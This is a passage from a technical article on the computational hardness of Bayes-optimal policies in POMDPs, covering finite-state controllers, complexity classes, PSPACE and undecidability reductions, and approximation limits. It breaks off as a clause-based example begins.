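# The computational hardness of Bayes-optimal policies, and what restricting agents to finite-state controllers changes

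## Bayes-optimal policies, finite-state agents and the complexity classes involved

A Bayes-optimal policy is a rule for acting that maximises an agent's expected reward in an unknown environment. The expectation averages over every environment the agent considers possible, weighted by prior probability. The concept is used in Bayesian decision theory and in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. Theorists treat it as a standard of ideal behaviour under uncertainty because it determines how much the agent should explore and how much it should use what it already knows.

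Even for small, fully specified problems, every known method of finding a Bayes-optimal policy can take exponential time, and for some problems without a time limit, no algorithm exists. Real agents also have limited memory. A simple model of such an agent is a finite-state controller, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Restricting the search to these controllers raises the questions of whether finding the best policy gets easier and what the agent loses.

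### Environments, policies and reward

An agent and its environment take turns. The environment emits an observation $z_0$ from a finite set $Z$, the agent picks an action $a_0$ from a finite set $A$, the environment emits $z_1$, and so on. The history $h_t = z_0a_0z_1a_1\ldots z_t$ is the record up to observation $z_t$. An environment $\mu$ specifies a distribution for the first observation and the probability $\mu(z_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$ of each next observation after any history and action. A policy $\pi$ gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every history. Together, $\mu$ and $\pi$ determine the probability of every history.

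Each step also brings a reward $r_t$, a number that depends on the situation and the action. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps, and the value of a policy is its expected total reward, $V_\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t\right]$. With an infinite horizon this sum can diverge, so the usual remedy is to multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $0<\gamma<1$ is the discount factor. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) interprets the discounted sum as the expected undiscounted reward of a process that stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$.

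Now suppose that the agent does not know $\mu$. It has a list of hypotheses $\mu_1,\ldots,\mu_n$ and a prior, which assigns them probabilities $p_1,\ldots,p_n$. A Bayes-optimal policy is any

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\ \sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,V_{\mu_i}(\pi),$$

where the maximum runs over all policies, including those that depend on the whole history. With a finite horizon some deterministic policy always attains it. A randomised policy amounts to a lottery over deterministic ones, and a lottery cannot pay more on average than its best ticket.

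A technician faces a machine with one of two faults, A or B, equally likely. Repairing the right fault earns 10, repairing the wrong one earns 0, and either repair ends the job. The technician can first run a test, which costs 1 and identifies the fault correctly with probability 0.8. Guessing earns 5 on average, while testing once and following the result earns $0.8\times10-1=7$. After one test, repairing immediately is worth 8, while testing again is worth at most 7.64, however well the technician continues. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to test once and then repair the indicated fault. A technician who knew the fault would never test, whichever fault it was, so one cannot construct a Bayes-optimal policy by solving each hypothesis separately and mixing the answers.

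An informed technician would earn 10, so ignorance costs 3 here. That gap, averaged over the prior, is the Bayesian regret:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi)=\sum_i p_i\Big(\max_{\pi'}V_{\mu_i}(\pi')-V_{\mu_i}(\pi)\Big).$$

The first term inside the brackets does not depend on $\pi$, so minimising Bayesian regret is equivalent to maximising prior-averaged reward, as *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. The minimum regret is usually above zero. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022), which also works with a finite list of known candidate environments, attributes this regret to the informative but possibly suboptimal actions the agent takes to identify the true environment.

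### A prior over environments as a problem with hidden state

In the technician's problem, the fault is hidden and the reading is visible. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) define it in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* as a tuple $(S,A,Z,T,O,R,b,H)$. $S$ is a finite set of states, and $A$, $Z$ and $H$ are the actions, observations and horizon as before. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ moves state $s$ to $s'$, $O(s,z)$ is the probability that state $s$ emits observation $z$, $R(s,a)$ is the reward, and $b$ is the distribution of the starting state. The agent sees only the observations. If each state emits its own unique observation, the agent can always identify the state, and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP.

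The technician's POMDP has seven states. Six pair a fault (A or B) with a display (blank, A or B), and the seventh is a final state for a finished job. A test leaves the fault unchanged and draws a new display value. Kaelbling and colleagues let the observation depend on the last action as well as the state, but enlarging the state space can convert between such conventions.

Any prior over finitely many POMDPs fits this mould. Suppose that the hypotheses $M_1,\ldots,M_n$ share their states, actions and observations. Let the new state be a pair $(s,i)$, where $i$ records which hypothesis is true, and set

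$$T\big((s,i),a,(s',j)\big)=\begin{cases}T_i(s,a,s') & \text{if } j=i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad b(s,i)=p_i\,b_i(s).$$

Observations and rewards follow the rules of $M_i$. The index $i$ never changes, and the agent never observes it directly. Since a policy can respond only to observations and actions, its value in the combined problem is $\sum_i p_iV_{M_i}(\pi)$. The optimal policies of the combined POMDP are therefore the Bayes-optimal policies for the prior. The state space grows only by a factor of $n$.

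Bovy and colleagues call this construction a hidden mixture, but it also has other names. An MDP with a prior over its transition probabilities is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) turns it into a POMDP in the same way, by adding the unknown parameters to the state. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes hidden-parameter MDPs, in which a parameter is drawn at the start of an episode and stays fixed until the end. Bovy and colleagues mainly study a related but different problem, multi-environment POMDPs, which have a list of environments but no prior, and the agent maximises its reward in the worst of them.

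With this construction, any method for solving POMDPs also solves the Bayesian problem, which is the special case where the hidden index stays fixed. The hidden state changes over time in most POMDPs, so a proof that POMDPs in general are hard doesn't establish whether this special case is hard.

### Beliefs

The agent's belief is its posterior distribution over hidden states given its history. After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule turns belief $b$ into

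$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',z)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(z\mid b,a)},$$

where the denominator only makes the probabilities sum to 1. The sum pushes the old belief through the dynamics, and the factor in front reweights each state by how well it predicted the observation. If the only hidden thing is which hypothesis is true, there are no dynamics to push through, and each hypothesis simply gains or loses weight according to how probable it made the latest observation.

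For the technician, a first reading of "A" raises the probability of fault A from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8.$$

A second "A" reading raises the probability of fault A to $0.64/0.68\approx0.94$, while a "B" would return it to 0.5. The probability depends only on how many more A readings than B readings there have been. If the difference is $d$, the odds in favour of fault A are $4^d$ to 1.

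When the hidden state can change, by contrast, an agent may remain uncertain of it. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four cells with the goal in the third, where each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1 and the other three cells look alike. The agent starts by assigning probability one third to each of those three. After it moves east without seeing the goal, its probabilities for the four cells, in order, are 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second such move they are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent's position keeps changing, and the agent never becomes certain of it while the goal stays out of sight.

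The belief is a sufficient statistic, so once the agent has it, no other detail of the past helps to predict the state or earn more reward. An optimal policy can therefore depend only on the belief and the time remaining. This turns a POMDP into a fully observed problem whose states are beliefs. That problem can be very large because each step can multiply the number of reachable beliefs by the number of action–observation pairs.

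### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller replaces the belief with a small memory. It is a tuple $(Q,q_0,\alpha,\eta)$, where $Q$ is a finite set of memory states, $q_0$ is the start state, $\alpha$ is the action rule and $\eta$ is the update rule. When observation $z$ arrives in memory state $q$, the controller draws its action from $\alpha(q,z)$ and its next memory state from $\eta(q,z)$. The controller is deterministic if neither rule is random. If it has only one memory state, its action depends only on the current observation, and the policy is called memoryless. A time-dependent controller can use different rules at each step. Bovy and colleagues note that over a horizon $H$ it is equivalent to an ordinary controller with $|Q|\times H$ memory states, one for each pair of memory state and time step.

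In automata theory the deterministic version is a Mealy machine, whose output depends on its state and current input, whereas a Moore machine's output depends on its state alone. In *Finite-State Controllers Based on Mealy Machines for Centralized and Decentralized POMDPs*, Amato, Bonet and Zilberstein observe that a memoryless policy takes one state as a Mealy machine but as many states as there are observations as a Moore machine. They also prove that for any fixed number of states the best Mealy controller does at least as well as the best Moore controller. A Mealy machine needs an observation before its first action, so the turn-taking above starts with $z_0$.

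Acting optimally can take much less memory than tracking the exact posterior. At a price of 1 per test, the technician can act optimally without memory by testing when the display is blank and otherwise repairing the fault it shows. If the price is 0.1 and there is no deadline, the best policy is to keep testing until one fault leads by three readings. A controller for that policy needs five memory states to store the current lead, from $-2$ to $2$. An agent that tracked its exact belief through any possible run of tests would need infinitely many memory states, one for each possible lead.

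There is an exact account of what such machines can do. According to *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, a piece from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, a deterministic rule from observation sequences to action sequences has a finite-state implementation if and only if it meets these conditions:

- it produces one action per observation;
- it is causal, meaning that later observations never alter earlier actions;
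- it has only finitely many distinguishable pasts.

Two pasts are distinguishable if some common continuation would make the agent act differently after one than after the other. Two pasts that leave the machine in the same memory state must lead to the same behaviour from then on, so the machine needs at least one memory state for each class of indistinguishable pasts. One state per class is also enough. A new observation sends every past in a class to the same new class and calls for the same action, so the action and update rules are well defined.

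This is a version for agents of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which identifies the languages that finite automata can recognise. The number of classes is also the smallest number of memory states that suffices. *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* (2013) sets out the general theory of such minimal machines. Merging states with the same future behaviour and discarding unreachable ones gives the smallest machine for a behaviour, which is unique up to renaming.

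*Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* also gives a rule that fails the third condition. The agent reads a stream of 0s and 1s and outputs 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is a perfect square. The rule is causal and easy to program. But if the past contains $m^2$ ones and every later input is 1, the next output of 1 comes after exactly $2m+1$ steps. This wait is different for every $m$, so there are infinitely many distinguishable pasts, and no finite-state machine can follow the rule forever.

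Over a finite horizon this obstacle disappears, because a machine can use a separate memory state for each of the finitely many histories. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. In finite-horizon problems, the restriction on an agent is a bound on its number of memory states, and the complexity results depend on how that bound compares with the size of the problem.

"Finite-state" can describe either the environment or the agent. Every POMDP in the definition above is a finite-state environment, but this doesn't limit the agent's memory, and Amato and colleagues note that optimal policies may need controllers of unbounded size. A finite-state agent can also operate in an environment with unlimited memory. For example, a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, consists of a finite controller coupled to an endless tape. When both the agent and the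 environment are finite, the memory state, observation and hidden state together form a finite Markov chain. A given controller's discounted value can then be found by solving a system of linear equations, one for each combination of the three. Evaluating a controller is therefore easy, but finding the best one is harder.

### The complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how the resources needed to answer them grow with the length of the input. For POMDPs the input is a set of tables of rational numbers. Bovy and colleagues follow the usual convention of writing the table entries in binary and the horizon in unary, as a string of $H$ marks. The unary horizon gives a polynomial-time algorithm enough time to step through the whole episode.

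P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the input length, and it includes finite-horizon planning in a fully observed MDP. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The classic example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes every clause true. A clause is a list of variables or negated variables, and it is true when at least one of them is true. Finding such an assignment may take a long search, but checking a proposed one is quick.

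Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that converts any instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y would give a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Hardness and completeness are defined the same way for the other classes. To prove that a new problem is hard, theorists usually reduce a known hard problem, such as satisfiability, to it.

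PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. It contains NP, because an algorithm can try every candidate proof in turn and reuse the same memory. A typical complete problem is satisfiability with alternating quantifiers, which means deciding whether there is a value of $x_1$ such that for every value of $x_2$ there is a value of $x_3$, and so on, that makes the formula true. Similarly, a player in a game needs a response to every move by the opponent, and a plan needs a response to every observation. Finite-horizon planning in POMDPs is also PSPACE-complete.

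The complexity class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, lies between NP and PSPACE. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, define it as the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. NP lies inside ∃ℝ because satisfiability translates directly into equations. For example, the clause "p or not q" becomes "$p=1$ or $q=0$". Problems in ∃ℝ may lack the short proofs that NP requires. The solutions of $x^2=2$ have no finite decimal expansion, and the equations $x_{k+1}=x_k^2$, starting from 2, soon produce numbers too long to write out. The class matters for finite-state agents because a randomised controller's parameters are real-valued probabilities. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) reports that the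 problem of determining how probably a POMDP agent can reach a goal is complete for ∃ℝ even when the policy must be memoryless.

The classes are nested as P ⊆ NP ⊆ ∃ℝ ⊆ PSPACE. John Canny proved the last inclusion in 1988. Nobody has proved that any two of the four differ. Schaefer and colleagues remark that even NP = ∃ℝ remains possible, though most researchers think it unlikely. So a proof that a problem is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard rules out a fast algorithm only if the class in question is larger than P, which almost all specialists assume.

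Undecidability does not depend on any such assumption. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however much time and memory it has. The best-known example is deciding whether a given program ever halts. Another is deciding whether some policy in a POMDP achieves a given discounted reward over an infinite horizon.

### Deciding, acting and approximating

Most of the theorems concern the value problem, which is to decide whether a given POMDP has a policy with value at least a given rational number $B$. One can restrict the policies to a class, such as controllers with at most $k$ memory states. The problem is a yes-or-no question because complexity classes consist of such questions, but an agent needs an actual policy.

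A whole policy can be too large to write out. With two possible observations and a horizon of 50, a deterministic policy must specify an action for more than two quadrillion observation sequences. However, an agent needs only its next action, and for finite horizons a fast method for the value problem would supply it. The agent can find the optimal value by bisection on $B$, then check for each available action whether it can still achieve that value after committing to that action. Conversely, a device that always acts optimally can be used to estimate the optimal value by averaging its rewards over many simulated runs, but this does not settle whether the value lies just above or just below $B$.

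Approximation requires only a policy whose value is within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The exact question can be hard merely because $B$ is extremely close to the optimal value, so hardness of the value problem does not by itself rule out a fast algorithm that comes within one per cent. With discounting, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after step $H$ contributes at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma=0.95$, an agent that plans only 149 steps ahead therefore loses less than 0.01. Its plan can be computed in finite, though astronomically long, time, even though the exact infinite-horizon question is undecidable. For randomised controllers of fixed size, *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) proved the exact discounted value problem NP-hard and listed the complexity of approximate optimisation as an open question.

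## Why planning with hidden state is hard

An agent that sees the state of its environment can compute an optimal policy in polynomial time. The standard method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. Let $V_t(s)$ be the highest expected reward still available from step $t$ onwards when the state is $s$, with $V_H(s)=0$. Then

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big],$$

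and any action that attains the maximum is optimal. Filling in the whole table takes about $H|A||S|^2$ multiplications. For 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps that is 2.5 million, which a laptop finishes in well under a second.

The method is fast because two runs that reach the same state at the same step have the same chances of every possible future, so they can share one table entry. For infinite horizons, linear programming finds an optimal policy in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the finite-horizon, discounted and average-reward versions of the problem are all P-complete, so spreading the work over many processors probably can't speed it up dramatically.

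"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, and an environment described by 60 yes-or-no facts has more than a quintillion of them. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) proved in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that with such compact descriptions, even fully observed planning is hard for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. This holds even if the policy only has to come within a fixed constant of the optimum. Because P and EXP are known to differ, the result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, although the proof uses rewards too large to write out. In the results below, the input is assumed to list every state separately, so their hardness comes from the hidden state and not from a compressed description.

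### What breaks when the state is hidden

An agent that can't see the state can run the same recursion on beliefs. If $b^{a,z}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $z$, then

$$V_t(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\sum_z \Pr(z\mid b,a)\,V_{t+1}(b^{a,z})\Big].$$

The Bellman equation still holds when states are replaced by beliefs, but no finite table can hold a value for every belief, because beliefs are points in a continuous space. Listing only the reachable beliefs usually saves little over listing every history of actions and observations, because two histories share an entry only if they lead to exactly the same belief, and in general few do.

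One can also search over plans. A plan for $t$ steps is a tree, with an action at the root and one branch for each observation that might follow. For a fixed tree, the expected reward is the average of the expected rewards from each hidden starting state, weighted by the belief, so it is a linear function of the belief. The optimal value is the maximum of finitely many such functions, one for each tree.

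For example, if the technician from the previous section assigns probability $p$ to fault A, repairing A is worth $10p$, repairing B is worth $10(1-p)$, and testing once and following the result is worth 7 whatever $p$ is. Among these three plans, testing is best when $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7.

An exact algorithm can store these linear functions in place of a table, but the number of trees grows very quickly with depth. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 trees of depth one, 8 of depth two, 128 of depth three, 32,768 of depth four and more than two billion of depth five. Practical algorithms, such as the witness algorithm covered in Littman's *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making* (1996), discard trees that are not best at any belief. According to Lusena and colleagues, the witness algorithm and the other exact methods they survey still need exponential time in the worst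 case.

### The reduction from quantified formulas

The failure of known algorithms doesn't prove that the problem is hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis supplied the proof by showing how to turn any quantified formula into a POMDP. The formula has the form

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\,\forall x_4\ldots\ (C_1\wedge C_2\wedge\cdots\wedge C_m),$$

where each $C_j$ is a clause. The formula is true if a player who sets the existential variables (∃) in turn can satisfy every clause against any setting of the universal ones (∀).

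A version of the construction works as follows.

1. A random draw selects one of the $m$ clauses, each with probability $1/m$. The agent does not see which.
2. The variables come up in order, one per step. If $x_i$ is existential, the agent's action sets it to true or false. If $x_i$ is universal, a coin flip sets it, and the agent sees the result.
3. The hidden state records the selected clause, the current step, the last coin flip and whether anything so far has made the selected clause true.
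4. After the last variable, the agent receives 0 if the selected clause is true and $-1$ if it is false.

With $n$ variables, the POMDP has about $4mn$ states, and a computer can write out its tables in polynomial time. All rewards are zero or negative, so the question is whether some policy has value 0.

If the formula is true, some strategy for the existential variables satisfies every clause under every setting of the universal variables. An agent that follows this strategy never incurs the penalty, so its value is 0.

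Now suppose that some policy has value 0. Every combination of a clause and a sequence of coin flips has positive probability, so the policy must avoid the penalty in all of them. The agent's observations depend on the coin flips but not on the clause. For a given sequence of flips, the agent therefore chooses the same values whichever clause was drawn, and those values must satisfy all $m$ clauses. This makes the policy a winning strategy, so the formula is true.

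For example, the two clauses "$x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or not $y$" are both true exactly when $x$ and $y$ differ. If a coin sets $x$ and the agent then sets $y$, the agent picks the opposite value and is never penalized. If the agent has to set $y$ first, its choice satisfies one of the two clauses, and the other depends on the coin. The agent is penalized only if the hidden clause is the one that depends on the coin and the coin makes it false. This happens with probability $\frac12\times\frac12$, so the agent's value is $-\frac14$. An agent that could see the selected clause would set $y$ to satisfy it and never be penalized, even when it moves first. The difficulty is finding one plan that works for every clause the agent might be facing. The hidden clause never changes during the episode, so the agent's problem already amounts to planning under a prior over $m$ environments.

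Deciding whether quantified formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so the finite-horizon value problem is PSPACE-hard. It also lies in PSPACE. An algorithm can explore the tree of histories depth-first and keep only the current branch in memory. For each history on that branch it stores, for every hidden state, the joint probability $w(s)$ of the history and that state. The best reward still available, weighted by the probability of the history, is

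$$W_t(w)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s w(s)R(s,a)+\sum_z W_{t+1}(w^{a,z})\Big],\quad w^{a,z}(s')=O(s',z)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,w(s).$$

The numbers stay polynomially long, and the branch never holds more than $H$ of these lists, so the algorithm needs little memory. With two actions, two observations and a horizon of 50, it stores at most 50 lists at a time, but it visits about $10^{30}$ histories, which takes impractically long.

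### Planning with no observations

If the agent observes nothing, the problem becomes easier in complexity-theoretic terms. A deterministic policy is then a list of $H$ actions. We can compute the value of a given list quickly by updating the probabilities of the hidden states after each action, so the value problem is in NP.

Blind planning is also NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete. The proof uses the same construction without the coin flips. A random draw selects a clause, and the agent then sets every variable without seeing anything. Its actions therefore amount to a single assignment, which is certain to avoid the penalty only if it satisfies every clause.

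Finite-horizon planning is in P when the agent observes the full state, PSPACE-complete when it observes the state only partially, and NP-complete when it observes nothing, so the difficulty does not rise or fall steadily with the amount of information. More observations never lower the best expected reward an agent can achieve, since it can ignore them, but each observation it might use adds branches to the plan.

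### Infinite horizons

The exact problem is undecidable over an infinite horizon. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved this for discounted, undiscounted and average reward by adapting a known result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter moves it to a new state with fixed probabilities, and after the last letter it accepts the word if it is in a designated accepting state. The known result concerns the string-existence problem, which is to decide whether any word has an acceptance probability above a given threshold.

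A probabilistic automaton is a POMDP without observations. Its letters are actions, its words are plans, and its state is hidden. There are infinitely many words to try, and the acceptance probability need not converge in a way that lets an algorithm determine when to stop searching.

A short proof of undecidability uses Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of words, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, has first words that join to form the same string as its second words. For example, taking (1, 12) and then (22, 2) gives 122 both times. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm solves every instance.

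An automaton with two states, "off" and "on", can store a string of 1s and 2s as a probability. When the digit $d$ arrives, the automaton turns on with probability $d/3$ if it was off, and stays on with probability $(d+1)/3$ if it was on. So if it was on with probability $x$ before the digit, it is on with probability $(x+d)/3$ afterward. Starting from off, the string 122 produces $1/3$, then $7/9$, then $25/27$, which is $0.221$ in base 3. The digits after the point are always the string in reverse, so different strings give different probabilities.

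To compare two strings, let each letter of the automaton stand for one pair of words. A hidden coin flip at the start decides whether the automaton tracks the first words or the second. It accepts if it tracks the first words and ends on, or tracks the second and ends off. If the two strings have probabilities $x$ and $y$, it accepts with probability $p=\frac12+\frac{x-y}{2}$. Now run two independent copies, and accept only if the first copy accepts and the second does not. The probability of this is

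$$p(1-p)=\tfrac14-\tfrac{(x-y)^2}{4},$$

which reaches $\frac14$ exactly when the strings match.

One more component makes a match exceed the threshold instead of merely reaching it. With probability $\frac12$ the automaton skips the comparison and starts in a state that survives each letter with a small probability $\beta$, and it accepts if it survives. After $\ell$ letters the total acceptance probability is

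$$q=\tfrac18-\tfrac{(x-y)^2}{8}+\tfrac{\beta^\ell}{2}.$$

If every word in the list has at most $M$ digits, two different strings built from $\ell$ pairs give values of $x$ and $y$ at least $3^{-M\ell}$ apart. Setting $\beta=9^{-M}/4$ keeps the last term too small to offset any mismatch, so $q$ exceeds $\frac18$ if and only if the strings match.

This becomes a discounted planning problem if we add an action that stops the process and gives a reward of $\frac78$ if the automaton is in an accepting state and $-\frac18$ otherwise. Stopping before the first letter gives no reward. A plan that plays $\ell$ letters and then stops has expected value $\gamma^\ell(q-\frac18)$. Discounting shrinks this value but can't change its sign. So some policy has positive expected value if and only if the correspondence problem has a solution, which no algorithm can always decide. The environment needs only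 about two dozen states, and the difficulty comes from plans that may have to be arbitrarily long.

The construction also shows why the discounted value is still easy to approximate. For the two pairs above and $\gamma=0.95$, the best plan earns about 0.0000043. The optimal value lies between 0 and 0.02 for any list of pairs, so a program that always answers "0" is off by at most 0.02. In general, cutting off a discounted problem at a long enough horizon approximates its optimal value to any fixed precision, without determining whether that value is just above the threshold or exactly on it.

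Cutting off the horizon doesn't work for average reward, because a reward that starts a billion steps from now counts in full. Lusena and colleagues use a construction from Madani and colleagues that turns any Turing machine into a POMDP without observations. If the machine halts, exactly one plan earns an average of at least $1-\delta$ per step, and every other plan earns at most $\delta$, where $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small. If it never halts, no plan earns more than $\delta$. An algorithm that could estimate the optimal value even crudely could therefore decide whether the machine halts, so no such algorithm exists. The abstract of the 1999 paper extends its results to "corresponding approximation problems" without naming the criteria. That extension can't hold for discounted reward with a fixed absolute error, because cutting off the horizon gives such an approximation.

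### How close a fast algorithm can get

The reduction from quantified formulas also concerns an exact threshold. When the formula is false, a policy may incur the penalty for only one clause and one sequence of coin flips. With 50 clauses and 20 universal variables, the expected penalty can be as small as 0.00000002. The proof therefore does not rule out fast approximation.

Lusena and colleagues asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the best value in a given class of deterministic policies, when no reward is negative. Their results rule this out for every $\varepsilon$ below 1, so such an algorithm cannot guarantee even one per cent of the optimum.

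| Policies the algorithm competes with | Horizon | A fast guarantee exists only if |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Finite | P = NP |
| Memoryless | Infinite, discounted or average reward | P = NP |
| Dependent on the current observation and the time | Finite | P = NP |
| Dependent on the whole history | Finite | P = PSPACE |
| Dependent on the time or on the whole history | Infinite, average reward | Never, even with unlimited computing time |

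For memoryless policies, the proof uses a deterministic environment that presents a formula clause by clause, and the agent chooses a value for each variable it meets. The agent observes only the variable's name, so without memory it has to choose the same value every time that variable appears. It earns a large reward if its choices satisfy the whole formula and 1 otherwise. Setting the large reward to 200 is enough to rule out a guarantee of one per cent of the best possible reward, because one per cent of 200 is 2, and a policy can earn that much only by satisfying the formula. Finding a memoryless policy that does at least as well as the average one is just as hard.

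For policies that depend on time, the proof works even with no observations. The environment is a chain of $m^2$ copies of the blind clause game, and the agent earns 1 only if it gets through all of them. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can repeat a satisfying assignment and always succeed. Otherwise it fails each copy with probability at least $1/m$, so it gets through the chain with probability at most

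$$\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)^{m^2}\le e^{-m}.$$

For 10 clauses this is less than 0.00005. The best value is either 1 or almost 0, so an algorithm with an absolute error of 0.4 could distinguish the two cases.

For history-dependent policies, the result concerns the optimal value rather than the policy, since a polynomial-time algorithm couldn't write out a full history-dependent policy. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem on interactive proofs implies that any problem in PSPACE can be converted into a game in which a player sets some of a formula's variables and random coin flips set the rest, and the best strategy wins either almost always or almost never. Lusena and colleagues start from this game, and their environment checks whether the final assignment satisfies the formula by requiring the agent to repeat its values clause by clause.

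The agent could cheat by changing its answers. Storing the whole assignment would take exponentially many states, so the environment secretly stores the value of one randomly chosen variable. An agent that contradicts itself on that variable enters a state with no further reward. The game repeats for $k$ rounds, so an agent caught early loses the rewards of all later rounds. If the original instance is a yes-instance, the optimal value is at least $k(1-2^{-c})$, where $c$ is a constant that sets how lopsided the game is. Otherwise, the optimal value is at most $k2^{-c}+2n$. A number of rounds proportional to $n$ is enough to separate the two cases.

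These hardness results are consistent with the earlier point that cutting off the horizon approximates a discounted value, because the hardness proofs let rewards grow with the problem. Lusena and colleagues adapt the chain of clause games to discounting by multiplying the final reward by $\gamma^{-m^2(n+1)}$, which cancels the discount exactly. If $\gamma$, the error and the largest reward are all fixed, the required planning depth is fixed too, and searching to that depth takes polynomial time. But this polynomial-time search is too slow to be useful in practice. For the 149-step plan in the earlier example, the running time grows roughly as the 149th power of the number of action–observation pairs.

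### Seeing the state some of the time

Real agents often get to observe their true state occasionally, such as when they get a position fix after a stretch without a signal. Bovy and colleagues show that whether regular observations of the true state make planning easy depends on what the agent sees between them.

In some POMDPs, every state has some chance of producing an observation that uniquely identifies it. The value problem remains PSPACE-hard for these POMDPs, even if this happens with probability $\frac12$ at each step. The proof adds these identifying observations to the environment built from a quantified formula. A policy with value 0 must avoid the penalty in every possible run, including those in which no identifying observation ever occurs. In those runs the agent has only its original observations, so it still needs a winning strategy for the formula.

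The proof depends on rare events. Over 20 steps, the chance that the observations never reveal the state is about one in a million, so a policy that fails only in such runs loses almost nothing. The proof therefore shows that finding the exact optimum is hard, but not that finding a good approximation is hard.

Bovy and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-complete if the agent always sees either the exact state or nothing, where the chance of a revelation may differ from state to state. After each revelation the agent knows the state, and until the next one it learns only that time has passed. An optimal policy therefore only needs to specify an action for each combination of the last revealed state, the time of that revelation and the current time. For 100 states and a horizon of 50, that is 127,550 entries, including those for runs without any revelation. Such a table is short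 enough to serve as a proof that a policy with the required value exists.

Planning remains NP-hard, as in the blind case, even when the chance of a revelation is $\frac12$ in every state, because an agent that needs a value of exactly 0 must have a sequence of actions that works even if it never sees anything. Partial clues, such as the coin flips in the quantified formula, raise the hardness from NP to PSPACE. The agent must respond differently to each sequence of flips, although the flips never reveal the hidden clause. Stronger conditions on the observations can make near-optimal planning feasible.

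### What worst-case hardness says about typical problems

These theorems concern what an algorithm can guarantee on every instance. The proofs need only one family of hard instances, built by encoding formulas or Turing machines in an environment, so they don't establish how common such environments are among the problems people want to solve. Lusena and colleagues point out that existing algorithms will be both fast and close to optimal on many instances, but that nobody can guarantee this in advance for all of them. The technician's problem is an easy case because its beliefs depend only on how many more times one reading has occurred than the other, so the number of distinct beliefs grows by two with each test instead of doubling.

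The theorems also concern how running time grows with problem size. Any single POMDP with a finite horizon has an optimal policy that some program could print out, so no individual instance is hard in this sense. NP-hardness implies that, unless P = NP, any algorithm that solves every instance correctly has a running time that grows faster than every polynomial on some sequence of ever larger instances. It does not establish how large a problem must be before this growth matters.

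A polynomial-time algorithm can be impractical too. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995) argued in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that fully observed problems can be solved efficiently in theory, but that large ones still needed better practical algorithms.

The designer of a planner for hidden state must therefore give up speed, generality or a guarantee of quality. Many heuristics give up the guarantee. One common heuristic is to act as though the most probable state were certainly the true one. This is quick, and it works well when the agent is rarely in much doubt. But an agent that follows it never takes an action just to gain information. The technician would guess immediately and never run the test. Lusena and colleagues suggest that experiments may be the most appropriate way to judge such methods, at least for anyone who needs an answer in reasonable time.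 Good results on test problems are evidence about similar problems, but they don't guarantee quality on the rest.

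## Hardness from uncertainty about which environment is real

The POMDP built from a quantified formula combines two difficulties: a clause that the agent never sees, and coin flips that it has to respond to. If we remove the coin flips and let the agent see the full state of its environment, it still doesn't know which environment it is in. Finding the Bayes-optimal policy is still NP-hard, even though each possible environment is easy to solve on its own.

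### The clause example

Take a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses. Each clause has three literals on three different variables, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Satisfiability is still NP-complete for formulas of this form. Each clause $C_i$ defines one hypothesis $\mu_i$, a deterministic environment that works as follows.

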